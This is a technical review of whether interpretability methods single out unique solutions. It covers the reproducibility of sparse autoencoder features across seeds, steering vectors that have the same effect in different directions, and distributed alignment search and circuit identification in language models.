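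To compare how much stable and unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set either N stable features or 4N unstable ones, chosen at random, to zero. They then measured how much of the activations' variance the SAE still explained and how much the language model's loss rose. Removing the stable features reduced the explained variance and raised the loss far more. The rarity of unstable features does not explain this, because at these average frequencies the 4N unstable features are active about 1.6 times as often in total as the N stable ones. Stable features do reach larger strengths, which may account for part of the difference.

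As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent. Slow training therefore can't fully explain the instability of TopK SAEs trained to reconstruct activations.

### Subspaces that recur when single features do not

The decoder vectors of unstable features are concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of stable features, with an effective rank of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of the unstable decoder vectors in one run also approximated the unstable vectors of other runs well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable decoder vectors in one run did almost as well on another.

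This suggests that the runs produce different vectors within a shared subspace. The subspace is large, though. Even a random 450-dimensional subspace contains, on average, 59 per cent of the squared length of any vector in 768 dimensions, so knowing the subspace gives little information about any particular feature.

Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 "true" features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features they learned for the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. Many sets of vectors in a plane can reconstruct the same points, so SAEs with different seeds find the same plane but learn different vectors within it.

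The data did contain information about the 20 true features. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations on which a single unstable feature was on, subtracted everything else the SAE had reconstructed, and clustered the remainders. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's own vectors were. But when they put these centres into the SAE and retrained its encoder, the SAE explained no more variance than before, so the reconstruction loss gave no reason to prefer the true features to the SAE's substitutes. The method also requires the number of features in the plane, which nobody knows for a real model. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature in a language model arises this way.

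### The most important features can be the least reproducible

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that features important to the output can be poorly determined, contrary to the pattern in the masking test. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, using reconstruction loss. They ranked the features by importance, meaning the rise in the model's loss when a feature's strength is set to zero in the reconstruction. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected among 50 features chosen at random.

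The exception occurs in models with *massive activations*, which are huge values in a few entries of the activation at a few tokens, often the first token. They can make nearly all the variance lie along one direction, the *first principal component*. The table gives this component's share of the variance and the percentage of features with a decoder match in another run. The last column is for SAEs trained with the bypass, a remedy explained below.

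| Model | Variance along first component | All features matched | Top 50 matched | Top 50 matched, with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 47% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 63% | 6% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 58% | 87% | 93.5% |

An SAE can build one dominant component from many different sets of features. Suppose the component is (10, 0, 0). One run might use the decoder vectors (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), each with strength 10. Their second coordinates cancel, so the sum is (10, 0, 0). Another run might use (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87), which give the same sum. No vector from the first run has a cosine above 0.25 with any vector from the second. A TopK SAE limits only the number of active features, so its training objective favors neither pair. Delisle and Tan prove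 that a single component of this kind can be reconstructed exactly in infinitely many ways.

They call such partly aligned features *tiles*. Each SAE had between 38 and 106 tiles, about one per cent of the features in use. At most 2.6 per cent of a model's tiles had a match in another run. Features almost at right angles to the dominant component recurred at the ordinary rate. A few SAEs also had one or two features that pointed nearly along the component, and these recurred in every run.

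Removing one tile causes a large error because nothing then cancels the sideways part of its partner. In the example, removing the first vector changes the reconstruction from (10, 0, 0) to (5, −8.7, 0). The error grows as the angle between the tiles and the component increases. If both tiles are at 80 degrees to the component, removing one causes an error of length 29, while removing both causes an error of only 10.

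Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the part of each top-50 feature's contribution that was perpendicular to the dominant component, which left that component intact. In four of the affected models, this caused 88 to 100 per cent of the average damage. In GPT-2, they also removed 455 features at once, each at least slightly aligned with the component. The loss rose by 2.4, half the sum of the rises from removing the top 50 one at a time. A high importance score for a feature aligned with the component therefore mostly reflects how the SAE has divided up the component.

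The size of the effect depends on how one measures importance. Delisle and Tan also ranked features by replacing a feature's strength with another positive value it takes elsewhere, instead of with zero. With the same SAEs, 83 per cent of GPT-2's top 50 features then had a match, but the figure for Pythia-1.4B was still only 27.5 per cent. Leaving the first token out of the ranking also raised the share of matches in GPT-2, from 5.5 to 70 per cent. Qwen's dominant component is less tied to the first token and explains 99.7 per cent of the variance even when that token is excluded.

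### Where the expectation holds

The two papers agree more than their headline results suggest. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples from large groups of features, so their test measures average effects, which a few tiles would hardly change. Delisle and Tan looked at the very top of the ranking. Across all features, they too found a positive correlation between importance and reproducibility, but it was weak, between 0.11 and 0.19 in every model. In GPT-2, 60 per cent of the top 300 features matched, compared with 47 per cent of the whole dictionary.

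The expectation also holds for the dominant component itself. Replacing its value with the average raised GPT-2's loss from 3.9 to 4.7 and Qwen's from 2.6 to 8.4, so both models depend on it heavily. One can also calculate its direction from the activations without training an SAE, so the direction is well determined and only the component's division into features is arbitrary.

Setting one feature to zero measures what happens when all the others stay fixed. But how far a feature can vary between training runs depends on whether the others can change to compensate, as with the reaction rates in a model of a cell. An importance score computed this way therefore can't replace a comparison between seeds, even if it uses the model's real output.

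Delisle and Tan's bypass removes the compensation among tiles by taking the dominant component out of the SAE's task. If v is the component's direction, with length 1, and x is an activation with the average activation subtracted, the SAE trains on

x − (v · x)v

and the bypass adds (v · x)v back to the SAE's output before the later layers run. The most important features then recur more often than others, as expected. The top ten matched at 1.4 to 2.0 times the rate of the whole dictionary in every model. Inserting the SAE into Qwen also raised the model's loss 44 per cent less than before. An SAE that spends nearly all its active features on the dominant component at some tokens has few left for anything else. On GPT-2's massive-activation tokens, the ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features this way.

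For an existing SAE, one can leave the partly aligned features out of the ranking. When this was done in GPT-2, 77.5 per cent of the new top 50 features had a match. Neither method makes the whole dictionary reproducible. With the bypass, between 44 and 68 per cent of all features had a match, about the same range as without it, so most of the disagreement between seeds has another cause.

### Penalties that select one solution

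A penalty can make runs agree by giving equally accurate solutions different losses. In the example, building the component takes a total strength of 20 with two tilted vectors, but only 10 with a single vector pointing along it. Delisle and Tan added a *magnitude penalty*, β Σ zᵢ, to their TopK SAEs on GPT-2. With β = 0.3, the share of the top 50 with a match rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. The average number of active features fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and the reconstruction error hardly changed.

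This is strong evidence that the original loss did not determine which features the SAE learned, since a very different set gave almost the same loss. But the penalty did not produce the single aligned feature expected from the simple argument. The number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to 1,307 per SAE, and the share of them with a match rose from 3 to 72 per cent. The strength of the penalty is also hard to choose. In another GPT-2 training set-up, β = 0.3 left only about 53 features in use and explained none of the variance outside the dominant component.

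Results from Gerasimov and colleagues show what the usual penalty costs when it replaces the TopK rule altogether:

| SAE on GPT-2, layer 7 | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81% |
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52% |

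At about the same accuracy, the SAE with the penalty needs 91 active features, while the TopK SAE needs only 32. Gerasimov and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of this tradeoff. They pooled the features of several TopK runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the features that recurred most often. After brief training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had fewer unstable features. However, some of the chosen features became less reproducible during this training, which suggests that the less stable directions help with reconstruction.

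*Weight regularisation* penalises the SAE's weights instead of its activations. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* describes TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M whose loss includes the extra term

λ(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

where the two matrices contain all the encoder and decoder vectors. Because every decoder vector has length 1, the second part is constant and the penalty acts only on the encoder. Among surviving features, the share with a strict match across seeds rose from under 2 to about 35 per cent.

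Matches may have risen partly because the penalty shrinks any part of an encoder vector that the training activations do not constrain. Without the penalty, that part could keep its random starting value. But matches between decoder vectors alone also rose, from under 10 to about 50 per cent, so the change is not confined to unused parts of the encoder.

The penalty also eliminated about 90 per cent of the features. With 40 active features per token, 1,699 of 16,384 survived. The 35 per cent that were shared therefore amount to about 600 features, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty, so the number of shared features rose much less than the percentage. The paper suggests that much of the benefit may come from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features might learn similar ones. That would fit Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller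 dictionaries agree better, but the paper does not test such an SAE.

The same paper reports that adding a feature's decoder vector to the activations changed the generated text in the expected way in 13.0 per cent of trials with regularisation and 6.3 per cent without. These figures include only features with a valid automatic description. All 300 features sampled without regularisation had a valid description, compared with only 185 of the 300 sampled with it. Counting the other 115 as failures lowers the regularised rate to 8 per cent, which removes most of the advantage.

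### A reproducible solution need not be the model's own

The easiest way to make two runs agree is to use the same seed, but that agreement is not evidence about the language model. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed. They concluded that another team's success in matching features between layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on the shared seed.

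A penalty can also build in agreement between seeds, though less obviously. Suppose one part of a model writes (0.5, 0.87, 0) into the activation and another writes (0.5, −0.87, 0), and later layers read the two separately. If both are always on together with equal strength, the activation always points along (1, 0, 0). An SAE with a magnitude penalty will then represent it with one feature, because the penalty is half as large as with two. SAEs trained from different seeds may all find this feature, and they will all be wrong about how the model computes its output. The single feature would be correct for a model that uses only one direction, but that model would have the same activations, so the SAE's training data can't distinguish the two cases.

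Theorems about unique sparse decompositions do not settle the matter either. They require conditions on the dictionary, for example that no two of its directions are too similar. Nelson and colleagues note that it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet these conditions. The theorems also assume that sparse features generated the activations.

Delisle and Tan also tested the features by intervening on the model. They took pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and copied the strengths of five features from one sentence to the other. The edit counted as a success if the model switched between "is" and "are" when the subject changed and did not switch when only another noun changed. Edits using features from the original top 50 never succeeded in GPT-2 or Pythia-1.4B. After Delisle and Tan excluded the partly aligned features, the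 success rate was 9 per cent in GPT-2 and 32 per cent in Pythia-1.4B, and matching features from other seeds did almost as well.

These edits show that the selected features affect how the model handles grammatical number. But edits to five features from the separately trained bypass SAEs had similar success rates (7 and 38 per cent), so the test does not identify one dictionary as the model's own.

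## Steering vectors with the same effect and different directions

A *steering vector* is a vector v that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. At a chosen layer, the activation h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers add the same v on every prompt, often at every token. It works like an SAE's decoder direction without an encoder to determine when it is active.

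Researchers commonly obtain v in one of two ways. One is to run the model on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as a request for a professional email and a request for a text to a friend, and average the differences between their activations. The other is to adjust v by gradient descent until the steered model produces the desired output, for example by giving high probability to a set of target answers.

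### Averaging and optimising

The average is the vector with the smallest total squared distance to the individual differences, so it solves a kind of reconstruction problem in which every direction counts equally. More data make it more precise. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares averages over random subsets of a 500-pair set with the average over the full set. For most datasets, 150 pairs gave a cosine above 0.95. This slightly overstates the agreement because the 150 pairs are among the 500. If the pairs vary independently, a cosine of 0.95 in this test means that the averages of two separate sets of 150 would have a cosine of about 0.86.

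Suppose that training a steering vector v makes the steered output match a target distribution. Near the best v, a small change δ raises the loss by about ½α²δᵀE[G]δ, where α is the steering strength and G is the output metric. Training therefore leaves v poorly determined along directions that hardly affect the output. The same formula holds for a decoder vector whose feature is active with strength α on every input.

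However, a well-determined average is not necessarily the most effective vector. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, compared the two methods on image generators that other researchers had improved with reinforcement learning. They looked for constant vectors that would give the original model the same improvement. They computed one set by averaging the activation differences between the original and improved models. They fitted the other by gradient descent, so that the steered model's predictions matched the improved model's at each step of generating an image.

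In a test of whether images contained the requested text, the averaged vectors achieved 21.5 per cent of the improvement and the fitted vectors achieved 94.4 per cent. The part of the fitted vectors orthogonal to the averaged vectors kept 96 per cent of the fitted vectors' gain. For a score that predicts human preferences, the averaged vectors pointed in nearly the right direction but were too short.

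### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors that produce code

In July 2024, Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, mentored by Alex Turner, showed how much optimised vectors with the same effect can differ in direction. He used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose activations have 2,048 entries. He began with a vector of length 7 that made the model answer in Python code when added at layer 8. He then trained a second vector to produce the same average activation at layer 16 as the first, using a single prompt that the model would normally refuse. After each training step, he removed any component along the first vector. He required each later vector to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

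This produced 1,558 vectors before new ones shrank to almost nothing. Roughly the first 800 made the model write code, and the effect became less reliable in the late 800s. For about the first 700, the next-token probabilities on the training prompt stayed very close to those under the original vector. From about the 1,030th on, most vectors produced either a refusal or an ordinary answer to the request, and from about the 1,300th on, most produced refusals.

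The average of the first 20 of the 800 vectors made the model refuse, which counts against two explanations for their shared effect. If the vectors differed only along directions that the later layers ignore, those layers would also ignore the average of the differences, so the average vector should work too. If each vector contained an equal, small component along one true "code" direction, averaging would preserve that component.

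Length seems to be part of the explanation. The new vectors had lengths of about 20, and those he shortened to 7 no longer produced code. Averages of several vectors worked once he scaled them up to roughly the original length. The working vectors therefore don't form a flat subspace, and the quadratic formula cannot describe all of them.

The experiment shows that steering vectors with the same effect and different directions exist, but not that ordinary training would find them, because the procedure forced the vectors to be orthogonal. The output probabilities were compared at only one position in one prompt, although the tendency to write code carried over to other prompts.

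### Optimised vectors without a constraint

Ordinary training can also produce different vectors with the same effect. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, gave Gemma 3 12B examples of the inputs and outputs of a Python function identified only by a random codename, then tested whether the model could say what the function did. Training a single vector, added at the codename's tokens, worked at least as well as fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation. Yet the vectors from five runs with different seeds had low cosine similarity with one another. They were also unlike the obvious candidate, the real function's average activation minus the codename's, which also worked well in early layers.

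In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) similarly found that averaged and trained steering vectors acted through largely the same connections inside the model, although the cosines between them were only 0.10 to 0.42.

Two vectors can easily have the same effect if neither has much effect, so such comparisons mean little unless the vectors work. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and steered them to mention the hint in their reasoning. Optimised and averaged vectors were almost orthogonal, with cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value, and the paper describes their effects as comparable. But in the setting where these cosines were measured, the averaged vector raised the rate of mentioning the hint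 by only 6 percentage points in the largest model, with a margin of error of 9 points. On another set of questions, vectors made by all four methods raised the rate by 24 to 28 points, but the paper doesn't report the cosines between them.

### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one steering vector. For small changes, the steered logits are approximately

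o ≈ o₀ + αJv

where o₀ is the unsteered logits and J is the same matrix of derivatives as in the output metric. If some direction v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + βv₀ have the same effect for every number β. There are then infinitely many equally good steering vectors, and no amount of data on the model's outputs can choose between them.

The algebra is correct, but it requires a direction v₀ with exactly zero effect on any prompt. J has one row per vocabulary token and one column per activation entry, so it has far more rows than columns, and its shape does not guarantee such a direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead appeal to J's low effective rank, which they define as the number of singular values above a threshold, but the singular values below the threshold need not be zero.

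Measurements of one of the model families they used suggest that it usually isn't. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the exact Jacobian of every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The largest singular value was typically about a hundred to a million times the smallest. Because these ratios are finite, each layer's linear map is invertible, and so is their product. No direction therefore disappears completely before the last activation. The final normalisation does discard that activation's overall scale, but the direction this removes changes from prompt to prompt.

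The output is still far more sensitive to some directions than to others. For the product of all 32 layers, Fernando and Guitchounts found an effective rank of 6.7 out of 4,096, weighting each direction by its squared singular value. Most directions are thus nearly flat rather than null, so adding a long enough vector along one of them does change the output. A test of the null-space argument therefore has to add vectors of a meaningful length.

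### Adding a random orthogonal vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector v by averaging the differences in middle-layer activations over 50 pairs of prompts. They then generated text with v and with v plus a random vector orthogonal to it, and scored the trait with classifiers. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the scores' standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average size of d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

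These values are close to what chance would give. With 100 texts in each group and no real difference, the average size of d would be about 0.11. But finding no difference is unsurprising if the added vector is short. Each random vector had length 1, and Venkatesh and Kurapath did not normalise v or report its length or that of the activations. If v has length 5, adding an orthogonal vector of length 1 turns it by 11 degrees, and the result has a cosine of 0.98 with v. If v has length 10, the cosine is 0.995. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether very different vectors have the same effect.

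The reported effect sizes also compare one steered run with another. A sweep over steering strengths starts at zero, which means no steering, but the paper gives no effect size for steered against unsteered text. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether two vectors with similar scores are equally effective or both ineffective.

Other results in the paper fit equivalence less well. In a test with 50 random directions per trait, the average d was above 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of model and trait. When Venkatesh and Kurapath varied the type of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used to extract the vectors. They attribute this to the classifiers' higher variance on these traits. But d is scaled by the standard deviation, so higher variance alone should not raise it.

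One test did use an added vector of the same length as v and measured how far it moved the logits. The table gives this movement as a percentage of the movement v causes.

| Trait | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | 54% | 94% |
| Politeness | 84% | 100% |
| Sentiment | 71% | 93% |
| Truthfulness | 59% | 105% |
| Agreeableness | 71% | 85% |

If the added vectors lay in a null space, these figures would be zero. In Qwen, a random orthogonal vector moved the logits about as much as steering did. Some of this movement may not matter, since logit distance includes changes to very improbable tokens, and a change in the output need not affect formality or politeness. Different outputs can have the same trait score, which is a weaker equivalence than the null-space argument implies.

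Venkatesh and Kurapath draw a more favourable conclusion because this movement was 27 to 53 per cent smaller than the difference between steering with v and steering with a random vector of the same length. But switching from v to a random vector removes v as well as adding the random vector, so one would expect a larger difference. If the effects of these two changes are unrelated, the squares of their sizes should add. For formality in Llama, this predicts a difference of √(119² + 64²) ≈ 135, and the measured value was 137.

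### Two vectors with a cosine of −0.54

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared v with the first principal component of the activations from the same pairs of prompts. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores never differed by more than a d of 0.27. The lowest cosine was for sentiment in Llama, where d was 0.19.

Vectors that point in such different directions can have the same effect, as in the earlier three-axis example. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the same analysis could equally have returned the opposite vector, with a cosine of +0.54. If steering along this component works, the two signs should push sentiment in opposite directions, and at most one should match v. Steering with the opposite vector would be an easy check. If it also gave the same score, the component would probably have little effect on sentiment.

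### Activation variance and output sensitivity

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from activations instead of computing J. They collected activations on 200 prompts and counted how many singular values of the activation covariance matrix were above 0.01. They found 57 to 63 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen, and treated the remaining dimensions as having no effect on the output.

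Much of this apparent null space comes from the small sample. With one activation per prompt, the covariance matrix of 200 activations has at most 199 non-zero singular values, so at least 95 per cent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 90 per cent of Qwen's 2,048 would look empty however the models used them.

More prompts would not solve the main problem, because the covariance describes how activations vary, while J describes how later layers respond to changes in them. Activations may never vary along a direction to which those layers would respond strongly. They can also vary along directions to which those layers barely respond, as Braun and colleagues found in GPT-2. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues prove in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) that the directions with the largest effects in an averaged Jacobian can account for arbitrarily much or little of the activations' variance.

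The covariance still gives a reasonable first guess at which directions matter. When Ostrow and colleagues passed directions through the Jacobians of four language models, those of greatest variance had surprisingly large effects compared with random ones. But the covariance can't establish that directions of lower variance have no effect, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the link between the two null spaces.

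### What a steering result supports

A steering experiment with an unsteered comparison can show how adding v at a given layer changes the output, but only for the strengths and kinds of prompt tested. The code vectors, for example, stopped working at length 7.

A change in the formality of the model's output is not enough to support the much stronger claim that the model represents formality along v. Venkatesh and Kurapath are right about this, but the trained vectors that differ between seeds are better evidence for it than their perturbation tests.

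Even if only one vector caused a behaviour, that vector would not have to represent the behaviour. Meral and colleagues fitted vectors that help an image generator write whatever words the prompt requests. The vectors are the same for every prompt, so the rest of the model must supply the words. In another experiment on Gemma, Wang and colleagues trained a vector that made the model choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger. They added the vector whether or not the trigger was there, so the condition comes from how the model responds to the prompt, not from the vector.

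## Subspaces and circuits chosen because they reproduce the output

A steering vector adds the same change on every prompt, so researchers cannot use it to find where a model stores a value that differs between prompts. To look for such a value, they copy part of an activation from one input to another. If the output changes as if the value had changed, they conclude that the copied part carries the value. Other researchers look for *circuits*, small subsets of a network's connections that reproduce its output on their own. Both methods select a part of the model by its effect on the output, so several parts may qualify.

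### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS). The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that might describe what the network does, and picks one of its intermediate variables. DAS then searches one layer for a subspace that behaves like this variable:

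1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record their activations h and h′.
2. Rotate both activations into new coordinates.
3. Replace k coordinates of the base activation with those of the source activation.
4. Rotate the result back and run the remaining layers.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent, so that the output moves towards y\*, the algorithm's answer when its variable takes the value from the source input.

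The network's own weights stay fixed. If the columns of V are the k directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the swap turns h into

h + VVᵀ(h′ − h)

and the training loss is

L = −Σ ln q(y\*)

Here q is the network's output distribution after the swap, and the sum runs over pairs of inputs. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The researcher chooses k in advance, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant that learns it.

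Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation matters with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two neurons are h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and it outputs yes if their sum is above 1.8. If the base input is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), copying x₁ from the source should change the output to yes. Copying the neuron h₁ gives a sum of only 1.54, but copying the component along (0.94, 0.34) gives 1.88. The network stores x₁ separately from x₂, along a direction that combines both neurons.

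They also trained a network to take two pairs of objects and answer yes if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces that represented whether each pair matched. Its accuracy was 100 per cent, whereas a search over groups of neurons reached 60 per cent. The DAS figure is the best of three seeds, so it does not show whether the seeds found the same subspace.

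Even a subspace with perfect accuracy can have more than one interpretation. In the language model BERT, DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". A second search split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The subspace may therefore encode only the two words, not the relation between them.

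### What the swap determines

With a single direction v, the swap adds (v · Δ)v to the base activation, where Δ = h′ − h. The first v reads how the two inputs differ, as an SAE's encoder direction would, and the second writes a change, as a decoder direction would. If v changes by a small amount ε at right angles to it, the result of the swap changes by about

(ε · Δ)v + (v · Δ)ε

Unless the two terms cancel, ε is a flat direction only if the later layers are insensitive to it and the inputs do not differ along it. For an SAE's decoder vector, the first condition is enough, so DAS should leave fewer flat directions than training a decoder vector on output loss does. When DAS learns several directions, rotating them within their subspace leaves VVᵀ unchanged. This symmetry is exact, so only the subspace can have a meaning, not its individual axes.

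### A direction that passes the test for the wrong reason

Using one vector for both reading and writing creates a different problem, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls an interpretability illusion. Suppose one part of a network has the activation (a, b). For one kind of prompt a is 1 and for the other it is −1, but a does not affect the later layers. b is always 0, but changing it would affect the later layers. The signal the network uses, s, equals a but reaches the output by another route. The output is s + 2b, which is normally just s.

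Take a base prompt with a = −1 and a source prompt with a = 1:

| Copied from the source | Resulting (a, b) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| a | (1, 0) | −1 |
| b | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Both a and b | (1, 0) | −1 |
| The component along (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the diagonal direction gives the source prompt's output. It reads the difference in a, which the later layers do not use, and writes part of that difference into b, which is normally inactive. The fourth row shows that this part of the network does not carry the signal, because replacing the whole activation has no effect. A researcher who saw only the last row would wrongly conclude that it does.

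This direction is not sloppy. If v makes an angle φ with the a axis, the swap sets b to sin 2φ, which is greatest at 45 degrees. Runs with different seeds would therefore find the same wrong direction, the diagonal. The output does not respond to a, but the loss still fixes v's component along a because the swap uses that component to read a.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Given text like "Mary and John went out. John gave a book to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name order inside that block and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each swap reduced the difference between the two names' logits. A reduction above 100 per cent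 means that the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is what the swap is intended to achieve.

| Copied from the other prompt | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Learned direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP block multiplies 3,072 hidden values by a matrix to produce 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values have no effect on the outputs. Most of the learned direction's effect depended on its component in those dimensions. In the residual stream, every direction affects at least one later attention head, so Makelov and colleagues removed only the component that doesn't affect the three most important heads, and the learned direction's effect hardly changed.

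Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test prompts had new names, objects and sentence patterns. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream direction has better support. The researchers used a method other than DAS to compute the direction that most shifts the three heads' attention between the names, and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.78.

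### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They note that swapping the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only about 4 per cent of cases, compared with about 70 per cent for the residual stream, so by their usual measure DAS had found nothing in the MLP block. They also warn that a percentage change in logits can be large without changing any answer. For example, lowering the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference.

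Makelov and colleagues argued that several parts of a model usually share a signal, so one part can matter without changing the answer on its own. Both measures are reasonable, but neither explains why copying one direction has a large effect on the logits while copying the whole block's activation has almost none.

Wu and colleagues also present a counterexample to Makelov and colleagues' test, a network with hidden values (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1). The third value carries x to the output. They calculate that removing the part of the direction (0, 0, 1) that has no effect on the output leaves only 20 per cent of the direction's effect, and conclude that the test would reject a correct direction.

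Copying a component along a direction requires a vector of length 1, but this calculation uses the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), without rescaling it. After rescaling, the whole effect remains. For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the output is 5 instead of 1.8. According to the reply, Makelov and colleagues do rescale, but this should make the discrepancy larger. The diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) also keeps its whole effect in this test, because the output of a network with one output depends on only one direction. The example is therefore weak evidence about whether the test works in a real model.

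Their general point still holds. Activations often vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so a correct subspace may well include some of that variation. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that rotating the small network's three hidden values makes the diagonal direction look like the genuine one. Their verdict on GPT-2 therefore assumes that the MLP block and the residual stream are separate parts of the mechanism. This assumption is sensible for a transformer, but the output alone cannot justify it.

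Makelov and colleagues show that passing a swap test doesn't prove that a subspace carries a variable in normal operation. Wu and colleagues show that a subspace may still carry the variable even if it overlaps with an ignored direction. Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, on factual recall, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A swap succeeds in that experiment if it returns the source prompt's answer, which would be unsurprising in almost any model.

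### Maps flexible enough to fit almost any algorithm

DAS allows only rotations as maps from activations to variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) considers maps that can be any reversible function. It proves that a perfect map then exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, provided four conditions hold: the possible inputs are countable, every layer gives different inputs different activations, each layer has an activation that produces each possible output, and the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers.

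If every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently flexible map can in effect recover the input from the activation, compute the required answer, and output an activation that makes the later layers produce that answer. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues tested this by replacing the rotation with a reversible neural network. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, these more flexible maps were nearly perfect in every layer. Rotations worked much less well in the third layer, which by itself might suggest that the equalities are no longer there. The flexible maps also exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights, which cannot do the task.

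The result was even clearer for the task with two names, where the algorithm's one variable recorded the order in which the names appeared. Flexible maps achieved near-perfect accuracy on untrained Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate at every stage of training. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

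The maps' accuracy was low when the test prompts contained names absent from the training prompts. For an algorithm that copies the first object, even flexible maps stayed near chance (50 per cent), which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited size. So the theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs.

These results are a reason to prefer rotations, but they do not make rotations completely safe. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not raise accuracy on small random networks, but it could do so when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input. A wide random layer contains many mechanisms, and some of them will do roughly what the algorithm requires.

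### Eighty-five circuits for one XOR network

The same question arises for circuits, which involve no learned map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that the researchers could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They tried removing each possible combination of neurons and connections, and called what remained a perfect circuit if it still gave the right answer on all the validation data.

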